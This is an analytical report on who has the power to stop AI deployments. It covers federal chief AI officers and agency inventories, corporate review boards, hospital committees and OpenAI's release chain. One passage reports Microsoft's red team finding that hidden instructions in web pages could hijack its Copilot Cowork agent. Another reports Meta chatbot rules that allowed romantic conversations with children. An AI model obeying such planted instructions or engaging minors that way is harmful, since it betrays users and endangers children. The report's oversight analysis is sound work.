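| Unspecified uses at NASA | Removed | Did not meet requirements | Not stated |
| Four high-impact uses at VA | Retired or moved back to pre-deployment | None | Not stated |
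| One high-impact pilot at State | Retired | None | Not stated |
| ICE's Hurricane Score | Retired | None | Not stated |
| ICE's résumé screener | Retired | None | Not stated |
| Coast Guard tool for spotting people in the water | Retired | None | Not stated |
| ICE's licence plate reader | Moved back to a pilot | None | Not stated |
| Energy's document search tool at Los Alamos | Independent review waived | None | The CAIO |

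A CAIO may have been responsible for any of these stops. Before attributing one to the CAIO, an assessor would want a dated decision in the officer's name and some evidence that the people who ran the tool wanted to keep it. Without that evidence, ordinary explanations are just as likely. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE in the way the agency intended. The résumé screener may have become an embarrassment after NBC News reported that an error in an AI screening tool sent ICE recruits to offices without training, though it isn't clear that this was the same tool.

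The absence of CAIOs' names is also only weak evidence that they did nothing. A CAIO who wants to stay on good terms with a programme office may let it announce the withdrawal as its own idea. The spokespeople who answered FedScoop had little reason to describe an internal quarrel.

ICE put the plate reader into operation in September 2025 and recorded its safeguards as in progress. The new inventory lists it as a pilot, with the safeguard entries deleted. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices only if the CAIO certifies it. DHS hasn't explained whether its CAIO certified the plate reader as a pilot after it had already been in operation for months. Without that certification, ICE had no right to the exemption.

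The July inventory also contains the most likely example of a CAIO using the power to reclassify. DHS raised the Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", a screening tool, to high-impact and supplied information about its safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) took this as a sign that reclassification can work. But DHS did not say which official made the change, and it also downgraded other tools. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard entries it had already completed.

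Downgrades were common before the deadline too. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those in the old risk categories kept an equivalent label, while 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. Only eight uses gained a risk label. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

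### One waiver at Los Alamos

The waiver in the table covers a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory for lessons learned. Energy recorded that its CAIO had waived the independent review and reported this to OMB. Energy also labelled the tool not high-impact, which is odd because a tool outside that category needs no waiver. Energy may have changed the label after the CAIO signed, or somebody may have misread the form.

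FedScoop describes the Energy Department as one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The previous autumn, reporters found about 20 agency compliance plans. Most set out a process for granting waivers, but no agency confirmed that it had granted one. The Labor Department, VA, the Export-Import Bank and the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., stated that they had found no use that needed a waiver.

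Agencies may report almost no waivers because they comply, which is plausible at VA, at least for the 90 uses with complete entries. They may also be relabeling uses, since the Oak Ridge tools needed neither safeguards nor a waiver once Energy had moved them out of the category. Or they may be granting waivers without publishing them. M-25-21 requires an agency with no waivers to state that publicly, so an inventory that doesn't mention waivers doesn't show whether the agency granted any.

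NASA's tool suggests that an agency could run a high-impact tool with a safeguard missing and no signed waiver. That is worse than issuing a waiver, which would require the CAIO to explain why in writing. A low waiver count is therefore reassuring only if all the agency's high-impact uses have complete entries and the list of them hasn't recently shrunk.

DHS has since given its CAIO a much broader waiver power. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including its bans on certain uses. One of these bans covers improper large-scale surveillance. Bowman objected that the CAIO can lift a ban without review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notice to Congress or the public, and with no expiry date.

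Waivers under the directive must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so a waiver of a minimum practice should still need one of the two grounds in M-25-21 and a report to OMB. But the surveillance ban is DHS's own rule, and M-25-21's reporting duty doesn't clearly cover it. The new clause makes the CAIO more powerful because a component that wants an exception has to ask and the officer can decline, though signing a waiver only allows a prohibited use to go ahead.

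Wilkinson doesn't report any use of the power so far. A possible test is a $125 million contract ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September for services that could monitor a million people. ICE said its own chief information officer's staff would assess whether any AI in the contract fits the directive, so the first judgement will come from the IT office of the component that wants the service.

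### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents use the phone app Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face or scan their fingerprints and compare them with government records. ICE began using it on 20 May 2025. According to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, which draws on a DHS document, people can't decline a scan, and DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens.

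Privacy officers made the early decision on record about ICE's use of a CBP biometric surveillance app. DHS staff had completed a screening form, called a privacy threshold analysis, which indicated that the app required a full privacy impact assessment. But privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that existing documents were enough, as EPIC (2025) pointed out in a coalition letter that November. Under DHS's policy on mobile apps, the screening form is only a first step and can't serve as final authorisation, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight*.

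DHS classified the app as high-impact for both ICE and CBP in the inventory it published in January 2026. By then ICE agents had been using it for eight months. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE still had to finish the impact assessment, monitoring, fail-safe and appeal process. MeriTalk reports that the independent evaluation and operator training were also unfinished. *US Department of Homeland Security*, an unofficial guide to the inventory, reproduces ICE's entry, which shows that pre-deployment testing was still in progress but that the app already had its authority to operate, a separate approval that federal computer systems need.

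M-25-21's deadline was still two months away at that point, so ICE had not missed it. Testing was an unusual problem for ICE, because CBP runs the matching systems, using a vendor called NEC, and ICE recorded that it did not train, test or evaluate the models itself. A reviewer inside ICE could examine how agents use the app but would have to rely on CBP for the error rate.

DHS had not published an update when the deadline passed, and FedScoop described the app as still in use. An update dated 12 June lists Mobile Fortify as still deployed and high-impact and describes its monitoring protocols as sufficient, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). DHS gave no monitoring results or error rate. ICE complied if it finished the safeguards by 3 April and was just slow to publish, but if it finished them in May, agents used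 the app for weeks when M-25-21 required them to stop. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told FedScoop that there should be "pretty big questions" about high-impact tools in this position.

None of these accounts mentions a CAIO reviewing the app, holding it back or granting it a waiver. The department's CAIO in late 2025 was Antoine McCord, who was also its chief information officer. Officials may have pressed ICE in private, since somebody set up the monitoring between January and June. But the app stayed in use during that time, and no source reports even a short pause. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) revealed that in June ICE was preparing to share a face-scanning app for checking immigration status with other agencies, possibly over a thousand.

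DHS labeled Mobile Fortify high-impact, but not ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that pulls addresses from records such as warrants so that officers can find people to arrest. In January DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46, including ELITE, as "presumed high-impact but determined not". DHS reasoned that ELITE only supplies addresses and that its output isn't a principal basis for any action. An officer checks the lead before acting, but a wrong address can still send armed officers to the wrong door. Because of DHS's determination, M-25-21 doesn't require it to measure how often that happens.

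### The personnel office and hiring tools

Officials outside the agency can also dispute a CAIO's judgement about which uses are high-impact. M-25-21 lists federal hiring as a presumed high-impact use, but OPM, the federal personnel office, advised every department in an August 2026 memo that most hiring uses are not high-impact. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026), these uses are writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, checking files before an offer and analysing hiring figures.

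The advice on job announcements is easy to accept because a manager reads the draft and can see what is wrong with it. Evaluating applicants is harder. A tool that summarises 400 applications and recommends 20 has a large influence on who gets the job, even if an official reads those 20 with care. OPM's reasoning depends on an official independently reviewing the supporting data, but for the other 380 applicants that would mean reading their files, which is the work the tool is meant to save.

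Staff cuts make this kind of review less likely. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, said in October that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because the resources were gone (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about AI in IT work and wanted strict limits on what the tools could do. Hiring offices may be better staffed, but an agency that relies on OPM's argument should be able to show that its officials have time to do the review.

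OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the memo was meant for "overly cautious" agencies that treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the advice on evaluating applicants. OPM also reminded agencies that a high-impact label doesn't prohibit a tool, which weakens the case for avoiding the label.

The memo leaves the CAIO's powers in place. A CAIO can still rule that a particular screening tool is high-impact, and M-25-21 gives OPM no right to reverse that ruling. But before August, a human resources office that wanted to skip the safeguards had to explain why a listed use didn't count as high-impact. Now it can cite OPM's advice, and the CAIO has to explain why the agency should be stricter. Alder doesn't report that any CAIO has tried to make that case.

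### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), provides the most detailed look inside an agency. Inspectors studied two general-purpose assistants, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, between October 2025 and February 2026. VA allows its health staff to enter patient information into both.

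The inspectors reviewed 135 prompts that staff had shared in an app on the CAIO team's site. They classed 79 as clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. VA already had a purpose-built tool for similar work, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient visit and drafts the note. VA labelled the scribe high-impact and applied the safeguards, but it did not give the chat tools that label, so they had none of those safeguards.

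VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that may be false. They cited a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, which tested AI on clinical documentation and found a hallucination rate (the rate of made-up statements) of 1.5 per cent. Asgari's team judged 44 per cent of those errors serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care if uncorrected. These figures don't come from VA's tools, and VA has no comparable figures.

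The CAIO's team supported adoption. It worked with the health service's National AI Institute to offer tip sheets and presentations on clinical use, and the team's site for VA GPT had 10,997 active users in 90 days. Programme offices and field staff could build or buy other AI without formal approval from either team. The CAIO could have ruled the chat tools high-impact under M-25-21, but VA OIG describes no attempt to do so. One AI leader explained the approach by citing guidance to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which is close to M-25-21's wording about who should accept risk.

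The AI leaders also didn't bring in VA's patient safety specialists before making the tools available. The specialists' lead on AI recalled only one meeting about AI with the health service's digital office. The inspectors searched the system where staff report medical errors, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and a doctor reading a faulty note couldn't tell that a chat tool had written it.

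The inspectors got VA to do more than its own AI officials had. They issued an early warning in January (VA OIG, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and VA then gave the patient safety specialists a seat on a committee that assesses AI. In May, in response to a draft of the full report, VA's Under Secretary for Health agreed to consider whether the chat tools need the same safeguards as the scribe, and to set rules on clinical use. A working group co-chaired by the CAIO's office will write the rules, with a target date of April 2027. VA OIG doesn't report any pause in clinical use in the meantime.

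VA's good results in April reflect completed entries for 90 high-impact uses. The department did not consider its chat tools high-impact, so an assessor who looked only at those entries would have missed the chat tools.

### Other audits and the Department of Government Efficiency

Other auditors have mostly checked agencies' AI inventories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that after an early review it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 of those agencies to correct or complete their inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that nobody verified whether DHS had described its AI uses correctly. GAO later found the required information in DHS's January 2026 inventory, according to EconoTimes.

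*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that DHS and ICE failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency, which seems to conflict with GAO's finding. Both can be right, because an agency can fill in every field of its inventory without telling the public how well a tool works. GAO didn't examine whether the tools were accurate or whether anyone at DHS could have stopped one.

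DHS had appointed a CAIO and set up a task force and several working groups, but its inspector general concluded that it still needed to do more to govern its AI, as Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reported. Auditors also found that the department had left 66 AI uses on its internal list out of its public inventory without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes. Keeping that inventory is one of the CAIO's basic duties. The public had no way to ask about the 66 tools, whether the CAIO approved the omissions or didn't know about them.

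The biggest gap concerns the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump set up in January 2025 and Elon Musk led for its first four months. Brookings warns that the inventories don't account for AI that agencies deployed through DOGE. The inventories therefore don't show whether a CAIO reviewed those tools, classified them or was told about them. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) describes court findings that DOGE staff had obtained private data without showing a legitimate need for it, and doesn't mention any CAIO or governance board intervening.

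The same commentary suggests that some lower-level employees also resisted. Those who controlled important data or approvals, and who worried about surveillance or their jobs, may have delayed AI projects or quietly blocked pilots. They would then have had real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, despite having no formal power over AI. Brookings does not count such cases, and thinks that some of the projects these employees held up would have been useful.

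## What review boards in companies and hospitals have turned down

M-25-21 doesn't apply to companies, so they have no equivalent duty to publish an inventory of their AI uses. Most of what outsiders know about a company board's refusals comes from the company, which can choose to disclose only those that reflect well on it. The AI ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM described several refusals to Reuters, whose investigation appears in Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). Hospitals disclose less about individual refusals, but at least one has published a count.

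### Projects refused or narrowed at Google, Microsoft and IBM

| Project | Who reviewed it | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to (Google Cloud) | "Lemonaid", a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | Refused in October 2020 | Google Cloud stopped taking any deals on creditworthiness |
| New features that read emotions (Google) | The Advanced Technology Review Council, over a dozen top executives and engineers | Held back in 2020 | Google Cloud began to review an older emotion service |
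| A service that sorts photos of people by four expressions (Google Cloud) | "Iced Tea", a second Cloud committee | Placed under review in 2021 | No outcome by September 2021 |
| Software that copies a voice from a short sample (Microsoft) | The Sensitive Uses panel | Approved with restrictions | Full release in February 2021 |
| Face recognition adapted to spot fevers and face coverings (IBM) | The AI Ethics Board, about 20 department leaders | Refused early in the pandemic | IBM later discontinued its face-recognition service |

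The lending case is the clearest refusal. Google Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. But the committee voted unanimously against the project because a system trained on past data could repeat discrimination against people of colour and other groups. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on both Cloud committees, described the vote to Reuters but didn't mention anyone who could have reversed it.

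Lemonaid also made its decision on one client a policy for all clients. The policy was a hold, since the committee told the sales team that Google Cloud aimed to develop credit tools someday, once research on unfair bias had caught up with the company's ambitions. The vagueness of this condition helped the committee, because a sales team couldn't satisfy it by running one test and filing the result. But it also meant that a future committee with different members could decide that the research had caught up.

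A panel may act differently once a product exists. Microsoft had already developed voice software that could restore speech to people who had lost it but could also produce a convincing fake of a politician. Its panel debated the software for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, so the final decision may not have been the panel's alone. Microsoft then sold the software, mainly on the conditions that it verify the consent of the person whose voice was copied and that a team including staff trained in its AI policy approve each purchase.

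Google did even less about a service it had released in 2015, which sorted faces by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The company-wide council decided that reading emotions from faces could be insensitive across cultures. Google kept new features off the market because of this objection, but a committee only placed the existing service under review, six years after its release.

The panels refused outright when a client proposed something nobody had built. They imposed conditions on finished software and opened a review of a service already on sale. This pattern fits Aghion and Tirole's point that a superior tolerates more harm when stopping a project has become costly, though five cases chosen by the companies can't establish a general rule. Someone assessing a company board should therefore ask for an example of a refusal that came after the company had spent money on the product.

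IBM lost one client's business by refusing. Christina Montgomery, the board's co-chair, said that manual checks for fevers and masks would work and be less intrusive, because nobody would keep the photographs for an AI database. This is a good reason to refuse, since it rests on a workable alternative. The client may still have got such a system elsewhere. Bill Foster, a US congressman, told Reuters that a company asked to give up profit for society will ask about its competitors, and he wanted laws that bound all vendors equally.

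Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe doubted that company committees could be truly independent or transparent. Microsoft still reviews sensitive uses, and IBM's board continues under a new name. Wired reported in January 2024 that Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team, whose founder had explained the emotion ruling to Reuters.

### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

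Microsoft publishes the fullest account of how a large company reviews its AI. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the review of a new generative AI product starts. The people building the product answer a small set of factual questions, and software uses their answers to assign the requirements the product must meet. Microsoft has added quality checks to this step. They are needed because a team that describes its product badly will receive the wrong requirements.

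Three kinds of foreseeable use or misuse lead to a separate Sensitive Uses review:

- **Legal status or life opportunities.** A system that decides who gets priority for healthcare would qualify.
- **Serious physical or psychological injury.** Microsoft's example is a safety alert system in an industrial workplace.
- **Human rights.** Cameras in a public space might discourage people from exercising their right to assemble.

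According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD, a team whose product meets one of these tests must notify the Office of Responsible AI, the company's central office for AI policy. The office also keeps a list of restricted uses. Under Microsoft's rules for deploying another company's AI application, a use in a restricted category "cannot proceed". A sensitive use goes to reviewers, who decide whether it needs further safeguards.

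The office may therefore have more power when it writes the list than when it reviews a product, because once a use is on the list, the reviewers don't have to win an argument with a team that has a launch date. But the office updates the list periodically, so an assessor would also want to know what it has removed and who asked for the change.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and manage calendars for office workers, qualified for sensitive-use review because it acts on a user's behalf. The company's Sensitive Uses team and its AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses, first identified the main risks. One was that someone could take control of the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document. The product team then tested Cowork against these risks and added safeguards.

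Cowork now requires the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It also won't judge an individual employee's performance. This matters to people who never chose to use the product, because a manager could otherwise have Cowork rank staff from their emails. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

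Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's health records and data from wearable devices, went through the same process. Reviewers worried that a user might mention calf pain but not a recent long flight, a combination that can suggest a blood clot, so the product team designed the system to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it, and Microsoft opened it to selected US adults in May 2026.

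Both reviews probably made the products safer, but neither is evidence that the reviewers could block a launch. Both products launched, and Microsoft doesn't say the reviewers ever refused to let them. A fair test of that power would be a product whose safeguards didn't work well enough by the planned launch date.

Microsoft has processed over 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019. More than 450 of them came between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly twice the yearly average before then. More than 30 per cent of these recent cases involved agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy. About 130 cases, or nearly 30 per cent, were custom projects for customers, including just under 30 projects in healthcare and life sciences. In the same year, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

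Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 450 it refused, delayed or changed. In 2023 the company said it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Without a count, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers turn down one project a month or one every few years.

Microsoft's wording makes the programme sound more like advice than control. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) described the team's work as "hands-on counseling", and the 2026 report uses "guidance" and "support" for much of the process. Microsoft may have chosen these words out of tact, since product teams are more likely to bring a doubtful project to an adviser than to a judge. An early conversation can change a design before anyone has to refuse it, but only if the product team is willing to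 listen.

Disputes presumably go up to senior management. A Responsible AI Council of corporate vice presidents oversees the programme in quarterly meetings. Smith leads it with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. Microsoft does not say who may overrule a Sensitive Uses decision or whether that person must give reasons. If Scott has a say, one of the people settling the dispute also has a large interest in releasing AI products.

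Microsoft's sales and support chatbot is a small deployment, but at least on paper it has a firmer stopping rule than the whole Sensitive Uses programme. Its team runs automated tests of whether the chatbot's answers are safe and match the source material, and halts deployment if the results fall below a set standard. That leaves less to argue about on launch day. But the rule depends on who sets the standard, and a similar rule would be hard to write for questions such as whether Cowork should be able to rank employees.

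### IBM's board and who stands above it

IBM gives its board a stronger written mandate. In a review of the board's first five years, IBM (2024) describes the board's mission as "governance and decision-making" for AI that the company develops, deploys or uses. The board has had its mandate since 2019 and is now called the Responsible Technology Board.

A project reaches the board through an AI Ethics Focal Point, a staff member in each business unit. The focal point asks what data the technology uses, who will use it and where, and whether someone could repurpose it to cause harm. If the risks look manageable, the focal point can deal with them within the unit. Otherwise, the project goes to the board "as necessary", and the review ends with a set of safeguards for that use.

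This arrangement saves the board's time for difficult cases, but it gives the focal point authority over what the board sees. A focal point works inside the business unit that wants the sale. If she decides that a project for a large client needs only a few safeguards, the board may never discuss it. IBM could reduce this risk by letting the board review a random sample of the projects that focal points did not refer to it, though the company doesn't describe doing so.

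The members listed in IBM's review come from across the company, including research, public policy, human resources and sustainability. One of them managed IBM's data and AI software products. Her knowledge would be useful when discussing what a safeguard would cost, but her membership also means that the people deciding whether a product is too risky included someone responsible for selling such products.

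IBM sets out no formal route of appeal. Its Policy Advisory Committee, a group of the most senior leaders, oversees the board, so a business unit would probably appeal a refusal there. It isn't clear from IBM's account whether the committee can reverse a refusal, has ever reversed one, or must explain its decisions. Judging only from this structure, the board appears to have a veto that the committee can override.

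The five-year review also gives no number of refusals and names no project that the board stopped. It omits even the fever-detection project, which would have been an obvious success to mention. It does list training courses, white papers and a catalogue of more than 60 AI risks. These may have prevented more harm than any refusal, since an engineer who knows the risks can avoid them early. But an assessor can't learn from them what happened the last time the board and a business unit disagreed.

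### Approval and automation at Meta

A board or an ethics officer can also make a harmful project easier to launch, because their approval reassures the people who work on it later. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them.

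Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and admitted that the company had enforced those policies unevenly.

If Stone is right, several departments and an ethicist signed a document containing a glaring error about children, perhaps because they read only a summary or trusted the team that wrote it. If he is wrong, they read the passage and accepted it. The first explanation is more charitable, but it is hardly a defence of the review, because it makes the people who signed resemble Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior.

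The approvals may also have made it harder for anyone else to object. Suppose a contractor who rates chatbot answers reports a flirtatious message to a thirteen-year-old. Her manager can check the rules, find that they allow the message, and point out that the chief ethicist approved them. She would have had a better chance of being heard if no ethicist had been involved. By Meta's own timeline, a journalist's question finally led the company to change the rules.

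In May 2025 NPR described internal Meta documents under which software would carry out up to 90 per cent of the company's assessments of its products' risks to privacy and society. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes before launch. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision with a list of requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them.

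Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated issues. Automation could improve the remaining human reviews. A company that ships thousands of small changes can't have people review each one carefully, and reviewers who have to check the colour of a button have less time for a chatbot aimed at teenagers.

The argument depends on sorting changes correctly by risk. NPR also reported that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people, so "low-risk" seems to cover more than most parents would expect. A product team describes its own change in the questionnaire, and it can understate the risk through optimism as easily as through dishonesty. Microsoft's questionnaire has the same weakness. To check either company's system, an assessor could give human reviewers fifty changes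 that the software passed, without telling them the result, and count how many they would have stopped.

### Hospital committees and their counts

Hospitals have an advantage over these companies in reviewing AI because they can often find out whether the tool was right. A hospital that wants software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can run it on data from its own past patients and compare the predictions with what happened. The committee then has hard evidence, in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

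An example with invented figures shows why the hospital should test a model on its own patients. Suppose a model catches 80 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly raises an alarm for 10 per cent of everyone else. If 100 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it produces 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. At a second hospital, where only 20 of every 1,000 do, it produces 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Nurses there would soon learn to ignore it, even though the vendor's claims about the model were true.

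The University of Wisconsin's health system, UW Health, requires this kind of local test, as *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes. Someone who wants a new tool fills in the first part of a form and presents the idea to the Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee. The committee then appoints a smaller group with expertise in that use. This group tests the model on UW Health's data, looks at how it performs for different groups of patients, and considers whether staff can act on its output. The committee can't approve a model until the form is complete.

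By August 2022 the system had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one "non-deployment" across nine applications. In the non-deployment, reviewers judged the model's performance too poor and kept it out of routine clinical use. Counted with the ten deployments, this gives a refusal rate of one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, though one more refusal would almost have doubled the rate.

Liao and colleagues use "retirement" only for tools that worked properly and were no longer needed, although an outsider would probably count the two retirements as tools the committee had stopped. One retired model predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As the department grew busier, the hospital put more doctors on every shift, which made the prediction useless, so no one had to overrule a sponsor who wanted to keep the model. The ten deployments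 include new versions of existing tools, so they aren't ten different products.

The same distinction would have made the four unexplained withdrawals at Veterans Affairs easier to interpret. Still, Liao and colleagues work at the institutions they describe, and they don't name the rejected model or say whether anyone argued for keeping it. Their paper shows that the committee rejected a model, but not that it could have rejected one the hospital's leaders badly wanted.

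The committee also doesn't fully review all the AI the hospital uses. It doesn't oversee models with no clear connection to clinical care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay. It may leave out AI inside a federally approved medical device if the hospital can't modify it. Tools that predated the committee went through a shortened process. Liao and colleagues admit that the committee may not know about AI that a vendor has built into a larger product and doesn't advertise as an algorithm.

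Duke Health, in North Carolina, closes one of these gaps with a broad registration rule. The rule, set out in Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, covers all electronic algorithms that may affect patient care, including both machine learning and formulas that doctors have agreed on among themselves. A sponsor at Duke therefore can't avoid registration by arguing, as a federal programme office might, that a simple scoring formula isn't AI.

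A model at Duke then goes through four phases with checkpoints between them. Developers first test it on past cases. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes the next phase, silent evaluation, in which the model runs on new patients before it plays any part in their care. This is a good time to refuse a tool, because the hospital has realistic results and no doctor depends on it yet. Oversight continues for as long as the tool is in use.

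Duke's committee was overseeing 52 algorithms when its staff described the system in a 2022 paper, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. That is a much larger programme than UW Health's, but calculating a refusal rate would also require the number of algorithms that Duke rejected, sent back for changes or withdrew. Duke Health's current website describes the registry and the checkpoints but gives no totals.

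*Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development*, also published by Duke, sets out the criteria that reviewers apply and the evidence that would satisfy them, with four worked examples from different phases. This helps outsiders judge Duke's decisions. Written criteria make it harder for a committee to approve a favourite project without enough evidence, because a doctor who disagrees can point to what is missing. They also make a refusal easier to defend, since the sponsor knew in advance what evidence it needed.

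Neither health system's figures are recent, and both sets come from academic hospitals with data scientists on staff. A small rural hospital that buys the same sepsis model may have nobody who can run the test.

### What a company's chief AI officer could add

The refusals at Google, IBM and UW Health came from committees, and none of the accounts credits a CAIO. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, but she attributed the voice decision to a panel.

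The nearest example of an individual stopping AI projects dates from before the title of chief AI officer spread. Alex Spinelli, then head of technology at the customer-service software company LivePerson, told Fortune (2021) that he had cancelled some AI projects there and at previous employers. The projects used machine learning to predict customers' behaviour from their data, and Spinelli believed that people should approve such uses. He named neither the projects nor the earlier employers, so his account is hard to check.

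Spinelli ran technology at LivePerson, and that probably mattered more than any power to review projects. An executive who directs the engineers can cancel a project by giving them other work, often before it has a name or a budget. A CAIO whose team builds AI for the company can do the same with that team's projects. But to stop the sales department from buying its own tool, the CAIO needs written authority to refuse it or someone else's support.

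A CAIO could be most useful for AI that nobody submits for review, which is where committees are weakest. Suppose a hospital has used the same scheduling software for six years, and an update adds a feature that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The clinic starts to double-book those patients, who are more often people without a car. The hospital bought nothing and started no new project, so the committee has nothing to review. A CAIO who receives the vendor's update notes, and can have new AI features switched off until someone has tested them, would stop this feature before it affected any patients.

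## Who can stop a model release at the leading AI companies

A company that misjudges a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time, can put it in the hands of millions of people within a day, whereas a hospital committee that misjudges a sepsis model puts one hospital's patients at risk. OpenAI has published its chain of decision in some detail. Outsiders can compare it with the company's decisions in 2026, when OpenAI limited one model at the government's request, slowed a second and cancelled a third.

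### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of the three areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

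OpenAI staff test a new model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. A separate report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend a release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model.

| Who | Power over a release | Who can overrule them |
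|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | The chief executive or his designee |
| Chief executive or his designee | Decides, and accepts the remaining risk | The Safety and Security Committee or the nonprofit's board |
| Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Can require safeguards or halt the release | The published commitments name nobody |
| The nonprofit's board | Can reverse the decision or order another course | Nobody inside OpenAI |

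The advisory group has no veto. Leadership can decide without it, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who settles disagreements within the group. If leadership dislikes a chair's recommendations, it can choose a different chair the next year.

The group makes the final decision on whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, much as a federal chief AI officer can declare a use high-impact. This power prevents a team from skipping the reports by describing a powerful new model as a minor update, but it doesn't allow the group to stop a model's release.

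OpenAI can also lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it would have to stay more protective than the rival and announce the change. The announcement is the most useful condition because outsiders can check it without trusting OpenAI's judgement.

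Outsiders can't check whether leadership followed the group's advice. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for a major release, but not the group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, so they can more easily notice if leadership overrides it.

### What the attorneys general added

When OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in 2024, the committee could at first only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman helped lead it (OpenAI, 2024). Less than a year earlier, the board had removed Altman as chief executive and reinstated him. In September 2024 the committee became independent of management. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full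 board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

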